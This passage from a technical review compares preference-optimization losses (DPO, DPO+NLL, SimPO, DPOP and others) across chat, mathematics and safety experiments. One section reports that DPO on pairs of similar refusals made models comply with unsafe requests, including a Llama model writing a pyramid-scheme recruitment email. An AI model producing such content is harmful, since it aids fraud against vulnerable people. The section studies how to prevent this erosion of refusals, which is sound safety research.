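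Here $y$ comes from the policy, $y_{\mathrm{base}}$ from a baseline policy, and $\mathcal{L}(r)$ measures how badly the reward function fits the preference data. The adversary lowers the policy's reward relative to the baseline wherever this is consistent with the preference data, so the policy gains nothing from high rewards that the data don't support. Swapping the maximum and minimum, then solving for the best policy, gives the DPO loss plus $\eta\beta$ times the negative log-likelihood of the baseline's responses. If the baseline's responses are the chosen responses, this loss is DPO+NLL.

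The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is bounded and belongs to the class of reward functions under consideration. That class must be regular enough to allow the swap, and the data must cover the policy used for comparison. Under these conditions, the trained model's shortfall against that policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of pairs. The guarantee does not extend to good answers that the data do not cover, so it is compatible with the worry about a quality ceiling.

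Two details of the theory support using less imitation than practitioners often do. The theorem sets both $\eta$ and $\beta$ roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so the supervised weight $\eta\beta$ shrinks roughly as $1/N$. The baseline responses can also come from the initial model, so that the supervised term would no longer imitate text written by others. However, the data would then have to cover the initial model's responses, which off-policy data may not do.

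In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues used the chosen responses as the baseline. They trained a Mistral model on UltraFeedback and a Gemma model on a mixture of about 7,000 public preference pairs, keeping $\beta$, the learning rate and the batch size the same for DPO and DPO+NLL. GPT-4 judged the head-to-head comparisons on 150 held-out prompts.

| | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, DPO+NLL | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, DPO+NLL |
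|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head win rate | 44.0 | 56.0 | 46.0 | 54.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 21.2 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 17.3 | 21.0 | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |

DPO+NLL was ahead on every measure, mostly by small margins. With 150 prompts, the head-to-head rates have a standard error of about four points. The officially released Zephyr model, also trained with DPO from the same starting model and dataset, had a length-controlled win rate of only 13.2, so the choice of DPO run mattered more than the supervised term. A further Gemma run, with the supervised term divided by length, scored 49.9 on GSM8K, compared with 45.3 for DPO.

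The main runs used a light anchor, with $\eta=0.005$. In the loss as written, the anchor adds 1% to DPO's initial upward push on the chosen response's likelihood. If the code used 0.005 as the full weight, the anchor would double that push for Mistral and add 20% for Gemma. Even then, it would be far weaker than the undivided weight of 1 that lets the supervised term dominate training. These runs suggest that a light anchor on other models' text is harmless and may help a little.

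### Training on the chosen responses alone

Pang and colleagues tested imitation by itself by training only on the chosen responses, without a preference loss. Llama's length-controlled win rate fell to nearly zero, while Mistral's rose from 2.4% to 2.9%. DPO reached 5.1% on the same data. Training on the rejected responses as well gave slightly lower scores for both models. Pang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's chosen responses are poor examples to imitate because the dataset was built for comparisons.

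The learning rate may also have contributed to Llama's collapse. Pang and colleagues followed a standard supervised recipe but did not report its learning rate. The earlier supervised training of the same Llama model used 2e-5, 20 times the rate in their preference runs. If they used the same rate, training could have damaged the model regardless of who wrote the text.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested the quality ceiling more directly. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. They then trained two Llama models on the rest, either by supervised training on the chosen responses or by DPO on the pairs. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval 2 score, then the average over eight benchmarks.

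| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.7 / 57.8 | 24.9 / 63.9 |
| Supervised training | 12.3 / 54.0 | 8.9 / 56.1 |
| DPO | 22.4 / 59.0 | 26.3 / 64.5 |

Imitating text by weaker authors made both models worse, especially the stronger one. DPO improved both models using the same chosen text, so a model can learn from the contrast between two answers even when it already writes better than either.

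In another experiment, Geng and colleagues trained the 8B model on its own answers. Its AlpacaEval 2 score dropped only from 24.9 to 24.3, and its benchmark average from 63.9 to 62.7. Supervised training did some harm even when the model had written the text itself, but far less than training on weaker models' text. The prompts differed between the two experiments, so authorship may not explain the whole gap.

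They also ran a style test that resembles the list example above. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Supervised training on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Training that also pulled the model toward the chosen answers would clearly have helped here.

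### When the chosen text is better than the model's own

Imitation works much better when the imitated responses are good. Pan and colleagues (a different group from Pang and colleagues) started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. They collected five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from various models and ranked them with a reward model. Supervised training on the best responses raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7% to 35.8%. DPO with the same chosen responses reached 37.6% when the current model wrote the rejected responses, and 36.5% when the rejected responses were the worst of the five. Imitation alone could therefore produce nearly all of the gain on this benchmark.

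They then varied the two sides of each pair separately. When the rejected response was always the worst one, using the best response as the chosen one instead of the fourth-best raised DPO's win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best one, using the second-best response as the rejected one instead of the worst lowered the win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%. In another test, improving the chosen responses while keeping the quality gap within pairs about the same added 7 to 9 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

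Geng and colleagues started from the same model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that the chosen response only has to be about as good as the model's own answers. Beyond that point, the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses matters most. They used DPO to train the model to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The result matched the official Tülu 3 model on an average of eleven benchmarks, even though Tülu 3's preference data came from much stronger models.

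The choice of benchmark may explain much of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues base their comparison mainly on AlpacaEval 2, where a model can score higher by copying the style of better answers. Most of the benchmarks behind the other result test knowledge, mathematics and similar skills, which are harder to improve by copying style. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, too, scores on MMLU and GSM8K changed much less than chat scores.

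Both sets of results suggest that a supervised term helps most when the chosen text is clearly better than what the model already writes. Neither group tested this with an anchored loss.

### Evidence from visual tasks

In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested a supervised term on off-policy data. They trained a Qwen3-VL model, which takes images and text as input, on preference data that other researchers had collected for a different family of models. They compared DPO, DPO+NLL, and supervised training on the chosen responses followed by DPO. In the third method, the supervised model also served as the reference for DPO.

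Supervised training followed by DPO gave the lowest loss and the highest reward accuracy, while plain DPO learned slowly. The DPO+NLL loss fell quickly, then more slowly, then faster again. Yu and colleagues think the model first adapted to the formatting of the data and only then learned the preferences. That would be imitation of the training text, but they infer it from the shape of a loss curve and report no benchmark scores for the three models. The losses are also hard to compare because one includes an extra term and another measures change from a different reference model.

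A separate test compared the best gains from DPO and DPO+NLL by type of task. The supervised term made results worse in most cases, which Yu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on simple examples. Counting was an exception, because the original model tended to state a total before counting the objects and the supervised term helped to correct this. The chosen answers were probably the model's own best samples, since their explanation refers to rejection sampling, which keeps only the best of several attempts. If so, the result shows that imitation can fix a bad habit, but it is little evidence about imitating text written by others. Yu and colleagues left the supervised term out of their main experiments.

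### The missing comparison

None of the studies reviewed here changes only the author of the chosen text while keeping the anchor fixed. The drift toward another author's style is therefore inferred from the loss and from supervised training, and nobody has measured it in an anchored model. Cho and colleagues measured how far their models moved from the reference, but not whether they moved toward the style of the chosen text. Meng and colleagues' Base and Instruct setups differ in both the starting model and who wrote the chosen text. CPO trailed DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all of these setups.

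The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who replaced ArmoRM with judges that compare two answers at a time to select the chosen text. With Llama, this raised SimPO+NLL's score on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 27 points and SimPO's by up to 20. With Mistral, the largest gains were 20 and 11 points, respectively. Better selection thus helped the anchored loss more, as one would expect if it relies more on the chosen text. But the new judges also changed the rejected responses, and the model being trained had written all the answers itself.

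A direct test would train two copies of a model with the same prompts and the same anchor, one on chosen answers the model wrote itself and the other on equally good answers by another author. Comparing both copies' new answers with that author's writing would measure how far the second copy had drifted toward it.

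## Do anchored variants reason more accurately?

Anchors have a better record in mathematics than in chat. Anchored variants outscored plain DPO in most mathematics comparisons, once by eleven points on the same data. But supervised training on correct solutions sometimes does as well as an anchored preference loss, and none of these studies included a well-tuned SimPO model trained on reasoning data.

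### Why mathematics might favor an anchor

In mathematics, the chosen solution is usually right because a program can compare its final answer with the known one, though faulty reasoning occasionally produces the right answer. A correct solution is usually worth copying, whereas a chosen chat response may not be, since it is only the better of two.

Paired solutions can also share much of their text. Suppose two solutions are identical up to token $k$ and then diverge. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the shared tokens cancel:

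$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}=\sum_{t\ge k}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\sum_{t\ge k}\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t}).$$

DPO therefore does not directly train the shared opening, even if that opening contains most of the reasoning. After the split, the two solutions often continue with the same words, which DPO makes more likely after the right number and less likely after the wrong one. The two contexts may differ by a single token, and this kind of similarity leads to likelihood displacement.

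A supervised term trains every token of the correct solution, including the opening it shares with the incorrect one. DPOP's penalty does the same whenever it is active. In SimPO, the terms for the shared tokens cancel only if the two solutions are equally long. Otherwise, SimPO makes the shared opening more likely if the correct solution is shorter and less likely if it is longer.

### The early evidence

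The best-known result in favor of anchoring comes from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. In its GSM8K experiment, the researchers sampled 30 solutions to each training problem from Llama-2-70b-chat and formed about ten pairs per problem. The table gives test accuracy after one round of training.

| | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
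| Supervised training on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Supervised training, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO+NLL | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

DPO+NLL beat plain DPO by 11.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH, far more than sampling error could explain. Its two-point lead on ARC could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about one point.

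The gains from the two losses are roughly additive. On ARC, supervised training gained 2.0 points, DPO gained 5.0, and the combined loss gained 7.0. On GSM8K, the combined loss gained 17.5 points, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, 9.6 and 6.2. But the model had to train on both losses at once to get this benefit. When DPO followed supervised training, accuracy on GSM8K and MATH ended up lower than after supervised training alone.

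Three more rounds raised DPO+NLL to 81.6 on GSM8K. The paper includes no plain DPO runs for the later rounds. It reports a search over several values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for its own method but none for plain DPO, so tuning may account for part of the gap.

Results from smaller studies are mixed. Liu and colleagues found that DPO+NLL scored almost five points higher than DPO on GSM8K, while Cho and colleagues, who used a much stronger supervised term, found that it scored half a point lower.

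DPOP dates from the same period, and the SimPO paper credits DPOP's penalty with preserving mathematical performance. *BPO* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later compared DPOP and Cal-DPO with DPO on competition problems. The study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the model's own solutions, pairing correct ones with incorrect ones. It used five test sets, including AIME 2024, which has 30 very hard problems. The last column below excludes AIME.

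| | AIME 2024 | Average of five sets | Average without AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.3 | 35.0 | 37.9 |
| Supervised training | 20.0 | 44.4 | 50.5 |
| DPO | 6.7 | 41.0 | 49.6 |
| Cal-DPO | 20.0 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| DPOP | 23.3 | 44.9 | 50.3 |
| BPO | 30.0 | 46.7 | 50.8 |

On average across the five test sets, DPOP beat DPO by 3.9 points and Cal-DPO beat DPO by 2.6. Almost all of the gain comes from AIME, where DPO solved two problems, Cal-DPO six and DPOP seven. Without AIME, DPOP's lead shrinks to 0.7 points and Cal-DPO's disappears. Results on the other sets are also mixed, with DPOP leading DPO by 5.8 points on a 500-problem sample of MATH but trailing it by 8.4 on Minerva Math.

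BPO, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, is itself a kind of anchor (and a different method from BDPO). In its basic form, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\min\big(r(y_w),\,-\alpha\,r(y_l)\big)\Big).$$

Because the loss uses a minimum, each step trains only the response that is lagging, so the loss cannot keep falling unless the chosen response becomes more likely. This basic version averaged 44.5, slightly below DPOP. The headline score of 46.7 matches that of a version that replaces the logistic function with a hinge loss, which stops increasing the margin once it reaches 1.

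Sun and colleagues used a learning rate of 5e-6, five times the highest rate tried for any method in the SimPO paper. This may have hurt DPO more than it hurt the anchored losses. Their supervised model also did as well as DPOP, so in this setup the rejected solutions added little.

### Twenty losses on one small model

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) has the broadest comparison on reasoning, and it does not propose an anchored method of its own. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with DPO and 19 alternatives, using the same code, data and learning rate for each. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at the GSM8K training problems. Li ran each loss with five random seeds. The four anchored variants, DPO and SimPO scored as follows on the GSM8K test problems.

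| | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Lead over DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 0.019 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.22 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

All four anchored variants in the comparison, which did not include DPO+NLL, beat DPO and finished in the top six. Li nevertheless concludes that no variant improves on DPO and that practitioners can safely use the original, based on a correction for multiple tests. Among 19 comparisons, about one will have a p-value below 0.05 by luck even if all the losses are equally good, so the Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by 19, which lowers the threshold to 0.0026. Only SimPO's result falls below that threshold, and SimPO is worse than DPO.

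Failing such a strict test is weak evidence that the anchors have no effect. For DPOP, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{53.62-49.76}{\sqrt{(1.80^2+2.27^2)/5}}\approx\frac{3.86}{1.30}\approx 3.0.$$

With so few runs, $t$ has to reach about 4.4 to pass the corrected threshold, which requires an observed gap of about 5.7 points. A true advantage of four points would usually fail. With this much variation between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a difference requires a true gap of about four points without the correction and about seven with it, far more than the one point Li states for five seeds.

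The correction is appropriate for testing whether any of the 19 alternatives beats DPO, but it is too strict if the only question is whether anchoring helps. The four anchored variants lead DPO by 3.0 points on average, and a single test of that average gives a p-value of about 0.04. This is modest evidence that anchoring helped, provided the five runs were independent.

The five runs for each loss may not have been independent. Li discovered after the experiments that the code had not passed the random seed to the component that orders the training data. For 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs ended with exactly the same final loss. It is unclear how identical training runs could produce the spread in accuracy that the table reports. Li fixed the fault and retrained DPO with three seeds, which gave a mean of 49.1 and much less variation. Measured against those reruns, ORPO's lead would pass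 the corrected threshold and DPOP's would narrowly miss it. That comparison is inconclusive because it mixes runs from before and after the fix, but it shows that the null result depends on how much the DPO baseline varied.

The implementations are also worth checking. Li's summary table describes DPOP as preference-weighted optimization, which is not what the original DPOP loss does. Li also calls Cal-DPO's training pathological because its loss ended between 10 and 45, but with $\beta=0.1$ the loss starts at 50.7, so those values may be normal progress toward a distant target.

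#### SimPO's settings

Li used published default settings for the variants instead of tuning each one, but set SimPO's $\beta$ to 0.1, a normal value for DPO. SimPO's inventors used 2.0 to 2.5 in their main experiments. SimPO uses $\beta$ differently from DPO, with $\gamma/\beta$ as the target for the gap in average log-probability per token between the chosen and rejected solutions. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the target is 5, so a typical token of the chosen solution would have to be about 148 times as likely as one in the rejected solution. The target was at most 0.8 in the inventors' main settings.

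A model cannot realistically reach a gap of 5. The loss therefore pushes almost equally hard on every pair, including pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. This might well damage a small model, so SimPO's last place is weak evidence of how a properly tuned version would perform.

#### What the supervised baseline and larger models add

Supervised training on GSM8K's own solutions scored 54.4, as high as the best anchored variant. ORPO's loss is mostly supervised, so the rejected solutions may have contributed little to its first place among the preference losses. But DPOP scored almost as well without a supervised term. A form of online reinforcement learning scored highest at this size, with 58.0.

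These gains did not carry over to harder problems. Li tested five of the trained models on MATH, none of them anchored variants, and their scores ranged from 26.5 to 27.0. SimPO came second and DPO last. The result still suggests that differences on GSM8K partly reflect how well a model has learned that dataset's style and answer format.

At 7 billion parameters, the ranking reversed. SimPO came first with 85.8, followed by DPO at 83.9, supervised training at 76.4 and the starting model at 75.8. Li trained these models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, and attributes the reversal to model size rather than LoRA because LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters. Li tested no anchored variant at 7 billion either.

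SimPO's first place depends on how answers are scored. The main results count only answers in the expected format. Under a looser rule that searches the text for a number, SimPO's score falls to 81.0, below DPO's 85.0 and barely above supervised training's 80.3. Format mattered even more at 3 billion parameters, where the untrained model scored 10.7 under the strict rule and 62.9 under the looser one. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that SimPO reasons better in larger models.

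### Mathematics after chat training

An anchor can also be used to protect a model's mathematical skill during training on chat data. The SimPO paper reports GSM8K accuracy for the same four setups as its chat comparison.

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
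| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |

CPO and ORPO beat DPO in every setup except Mistral-Instruct, where DPO lost almost nothing. On Llama-3-Instruct, DPO and SimPO lost 18 to 19 points, while CPO lost about one and ORPO four. The other two objectives with a supervised term, SLiC-HF and RRHF, lost two to three points there. RRHF also had the worst result in the comparison, 4.8% on Mistral-Base, although some labels for the Base setups seem to be swapped in the source tables.

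One experiment isolated the effect of the supervised term by adding it to SimPO, using Llama-3-Instruct and pairs ranked by ArmoRM. This anchor raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7 to 64.1, recovering about two thirds of the accuracy lost under SimPO. It also lowered chat quality, as measured by AlpacaEval 2, by twelve points.

Models can also keep their GSM8K accuracy without a supervised term. KTO, which has none, kept or improved accuracy on Mistral-Base, though it lost almost 12 points on Llama-3-Instruct. When SimPO's inventors later trained Gemma-2-9B, both DPO and SimPO left its score slightly above the starting 87.4. In a different version of the test, Llama-3-Instruct started at 78.5 and scored 77.0 after SimPO training at half the learning rate, compared with 57.4 at the full rate.

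The size of the loss is also uncertain. Pang and colleagues ran GSM8K again on the published Base models and got quite different results.

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.5 | 38.5 |
| DPO | 52.5 | 30.5 |
| SimPO | 51.5 | 35.5 |
| CPO | 54.5 | 35.5 |
| MixDPO | 54.0 | 38.5 |

On Llama-3-8B, every method now improved on the starting model. SimPO scored 51.5 instead of 31.5, although both scores should be for the same model. CPO still led DPO on both models, but by only two points on Llama.

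Every GSM8K score in this evaluation is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 problems, since this pattern would be very unlikely with all 1,319 test problems. With 200 problems, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so most of the differences between methods are within sampling error.

A small sample alone cannot explain a 20-point change, especially since the Llama starting model scored almost the same in both evaluations. The prompt format or the way the test extracts answers seems a more likely cause. The SimPO paper lists mismatched chat templates among the possible reasons for its models' low scores. Part of the apparent loss of mathematical ability after DPO and SimPO may therefore be a change in how the models presented their answers.

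### Longer reasoning

Researchers now commonly add a supervised term when training models to reason, often without testing whether it is needed. *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (2025) adds one to DPO to stabilize training. *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) adds one for models that read both text and images, because plain DPO on a large dataset led to repetitive answers and poor explanations. Its mixed loss combines DPO with two anchors. The first is a supervised term divided by length. The second scores each response separately, raising the chosen response's implicit reward above a moving threshold and lowering the rejected one's below it. *Skywork R1V2* (2025) uses the same mixture to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

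Training with the mixture raised InternVL2-8B's accuracy on M3CoT, a set of reasoning questions about images, from 59.3 to 79.2, while supervised training on the same chosen answers reached only 67.8. This is good evidence for including the rejected answers, but it does not show how much of the gain came from the anchors and how much from DPO.

Min, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Imitate, Explore, and Self-Improve*, tested the effect of the supervised term separately. They were trying to reproduce "slow-thinking" models, which write a long train of thought before the solution. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,100 examples from existing slow-thinking models. Then they ran DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect responses, using either the whole response or only the thought, with and without a supervised loss. GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

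| DPO applied to | Supervised loss | MATH (500 problems) | AIME (30) | GPQA (198) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought and solution | No | 86.2 | 33.3 | 52.5 | 57.4 |
| Thought and solution | Yes | 87.2 | 26.7 | 43.9 | 52.6 |
| Thought only | No | 85.4 | 46.7 | 51.0 | 61.0 |
| Thought only | Yes | 87.6 | 33.3 | 50.5 | 57.1 |

The supervised loss lowered the average by four to five points, both when DPO covered the whole response and when it covered only the thought. But the average gives each AIME problem almost 17 times the weight of a MATH problem. When all 728 problems count equally, the model solved 14 fewer with the supervised loss in the whole-response case and 6 more in the thought-only case. Min and colleagues also warn that their results fluctuated between runs. The supervised loss therefore probably made little difference to a model that had just been through supervised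 training on good examples.

### Alternating the two losses

Training can also alternate between a supervised loss and DPO instead of adding the two losses together. Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) tried this in *LOOKALIKE* on the unusual mathematics task of writing plausible wrong options for multiple-choice questions. Given a question and a description of a student's mistake, the model must work out the answer the student would reach. For example, a student who is asked for 130% of 40 and finds 13% instead would answer 5.2. A second model does the reverse and describes the mistake behind a wrong answer.

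They compared three methods: DPOP, a joint loss equivalent to DPO+NLL, and alternation between supervised and DPO training, switching after every batch or every epoch. They tested each on two sets of preference pairs. One set used teacher-written wrong answers, preferring the one that matched a given mistake over the question's others. The other used the model's own inconsistent outputs as rejected responses. They scored wrong answers by exact match and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the descriptions.

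| | Teachers' pairs: answers | Teachers' pairs: descriptions | Model's errors: answers | Model's errors: descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 | 54.0 | 48.0 | 49.3 |
| DPOP | 47.8 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| DPO+NLL | 49.1 | 52.4 | 49.6 | 49.7 |
| Alternating by batch | 49.7 | 55.7 | 50.8 | 57.2 |
| Alternating by epoch | 51.4 | 57.0 | 51.6 | 56.6 |

Both standard anchors slightly improved the wrong answers, which require the model to carry out a calculation exactly. They helped less with the descriptions, which can be worded in many ways, and made the descriptions worse with the teachers' pairs. Alternation scored higher than plain DPO in every column, by up to eight points.

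Parikh and colleagues attribute the advantage to conflicting gradients, which they say hamper a joint loss. This explanation is doubtful for switching by batch. With small steps, a supervised step followed by a DPO step moves the parameters almost exactly as far as two steps on the average of the two losses would. The weight of the supervised term may matter more. Their joint loss multiplies this term by $\lambda\beta$, which is about 0.1 if $\beta$ is near 0.1 and $\lambda$ near 1, whereas alternation gives the supervised loss its full weight in half of all steps. Running the joint loss with a heavier supervised term would show whether alternation itself matters.

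## Does anchoring prevent lost refusals and lost skills?

A supervised term can stop DPO from making a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, but in the most direct comparison, training on more distinct pairs worked better. Anchoring also does not guarantee that a model keeps its other skills. One model trained with a fairly strong anchor lost 30 points on a simple classification task, though the study had no run without the anchor for comparison.

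### How training on refusals made models comply

Razin and colleagues tested how likelihood displacement affects training a model to refuse unsafe requests. They took unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train, either Gemma-2B-IT or Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals were always preferred over non-refusals. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one. Choosing at random in those cases gave similar results.

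Both models already refused most of the requests, so more than 70% of the pairs were two refusals. One prompt was a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. The chosen and rejected responses were both short, polite refusals with almost the same wording, but after DPO, Llama wrote the email.

On the training prompts, DPO cut the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The models were not trained for helpfulness, so these drops were not the loss of safety that developers often accept in exchange for it.

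The one-token experiments suggest how this can happen. A language model scores each next token by comparing its internal state with a fixed vector for that token. A DPO step on a one-token pair moves the internal state along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors, so the tokens whose vectors point most in that direction gain the most. When the two tokens have similar meanings, subtracting one vector from the other removes most of what they share. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" has a component of only 0.16 along the "No" vector and one of 3.14 at right angles to it. Training the model to prefer "No" therefore did little to promote "No" itself, and "yes" and "Yeah" were among the tokens that gained.

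Two similar refusals may work the same way, since both refuse. This is partly an analogy, because Razin and colleagues could not derive which kinds of text gain the lost probability when responses are longer. That is one reason they chose a task where the outcomes are easy to sort.

### A score for similar pairs

Their theory does predict which pairs cause the most displacement. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden states (its internal vectors just before it writes each token) over the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum over the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score is

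$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

This score has the same form as the condition for likelihood displacement, with hidden states in place of gradients. Razin and colleagues derive it by treating the hidden states as if training could adjust each one freely. Part of the gradient overlap then becomes a weighted sum of products of hidden states. The weights are mostly positive in real models, so the researchers set every weight to one. Computing the score requires only one pass of the model over the data and no gradients.

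To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest. They ran DPO separately on each subset. For all three models they tried, the higher a subset's scores, the more the log-probability of its chosen responses fell, except in the lowest-scoring subset, where it rose. The similarity of the two responses' final hidden states did not predict the fall.

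The basic score has a length bias. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the products between hidden states are positive, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score by adding terms. For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues averaged over tokens instead of summing.

### A supervised term or better pairs?

The paper then compares three ways of preventing the lost refusals. The first added a supervised term to DPO. The second replaced the models' own responses with human-labeled responses from a varied set of other models. The third kept the original data but trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The table gives the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability and what happened to refusals. The paper charts the refusal rates for the last three runs, and the table describes them in words.

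| | Gemma, change in chosen log-probability | Llama, change in chosen log-probability | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | 80.5% → 54.8% (Gemma), 74.4% → 33.4% (Llama) |
| DPO+NLL | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO, human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Higher than with DPO+NLL |

As an anchor should, the supervised term turned a large fall in the chosen responses' likelihood into a rise, and the models kept refusing. Filtering left most of the fall on Gemma and more than half of it on Llama, yet it produced more refusals than the supervised term did. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement harmless. The likelihood of the chosen response is therefore a poor measure of whether safety training has worked. The likelihood changes followed the same pattern when Razin and colleagues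 replaced DPO with IPO.

The makeup of the pairs may explain why the supervised term achieved less. More than 70% of pairs contained two refusals. If 74.4% of Llama's sampled responses were refusals, in line with its measured refusal rate, then fewer than 9% of pairs contained one refusal and one harmful answer, and more than 21% contained two harmful answers. When both answers are harmful, the supervised term trains the model to write the preferred one.

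Filtering out pairs with high CHES scores prevented most of the drop in refusals. It worked about equally well when up to 15% of the pairs were kept, but the drop returned when more were kept. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have high CHES scores, so the remaining data probably consisted largely of refusals paired with harmful answers. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, also lowered the refusal rate.

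Filtering thus changed what the model learned from the data as well as how much displacement the data caused. A simpler rule, keeping only the pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, might work equally well without a score. DPO also doesn't always need an anchor, since the chosen responses in the human-labeled pairs became more likely without one.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that filtering discards pairs that may contain useful information. Their alternative, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It combines the results into an update, so it can learn from pairs whose two responses are similar without running a DPO-style loss on them.

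The objection is weak for refusals, because a model learns almost nothing about when to refuse from a choice between two near-identical refusals. It is stronger for chat, where CHES filtering lowered AlpacaEval 2 scores. Razin and colleagues leave open whether their filter helps with general instruction following, and they don't claim that displacement is usually harmful.

### An anchored model that lost a skill

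Those pairs were meant to teach refusal, but training can also damage skills that the preference data barely cover. Yuan (2026) reports such damage in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, after training Qwen3.5-4B to answer questions about company filings. The loss combined length-normalized DPO, with $\beta=0.5$, and a length-normalized supervised term with a weight of 0.5.

This is a fairly strong anchor. At the start, the chosen response's average log-probability has 3 times the weight of the rejected response's. That ratio rises to 22 at a margin of 3 and to about 1,100 at a margin of 7. Without the supervised term, the two weights would always be equal.

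About two thirds of the 647 preference pairs set a long analytical answer against a shortened version without its figures and dates. The rest set a correct software command against the same command with the wrong tool name. Yuan then tested three skills on 160 items each:

- **Extraction:** copying a company's stock symbol, a section number and a date from a passage into a fixed format.
- **JSON calls:** writing a structured command that names the right tool and its inputs.
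- **Routing:** assigning a query to one of five categories by writing its label.

A standard significance test can miss a real loss if the sample is too small, so Yuan used an equivalence test. A skill counted as preserved only if two 90% confidence intervals for the change, one across training runs and one across test items, both lay entirely within 5 points of zero. The change also had to stay within 5 points in at least seven of the eight runs. Yuan set these criteria after pilot runs with two random seeds and before running the other six. Leaving out the pilot seeds does not change any verdict.

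| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change | 90% interval across items | Preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.5 | 97.0 | −0.6 | −1.8 to +0.9 | Yes |
| JSON calls | 98.8 | 95.2 | −3.5 | −5.3 to −2.0 | Not shown |
| Routing | 93.8 | 63.6 | −30.2 | −34.9 to −25.5 | No |

The chosen responses were almost exactly as likely after training as before. More than 96% of the final margin of about 7 came from suppressing the rejected responses, whose typical token became over a million times less likely. These figures are for the compressed, 4-bit model that Yuan used for training. When the same trained weights were added to the uncompressed model, the margin was about 3 and the typical rejected token became nearly 400 times less likely. Margin size is a poor guide to quality, and here it also depended heavily on numerical precision.

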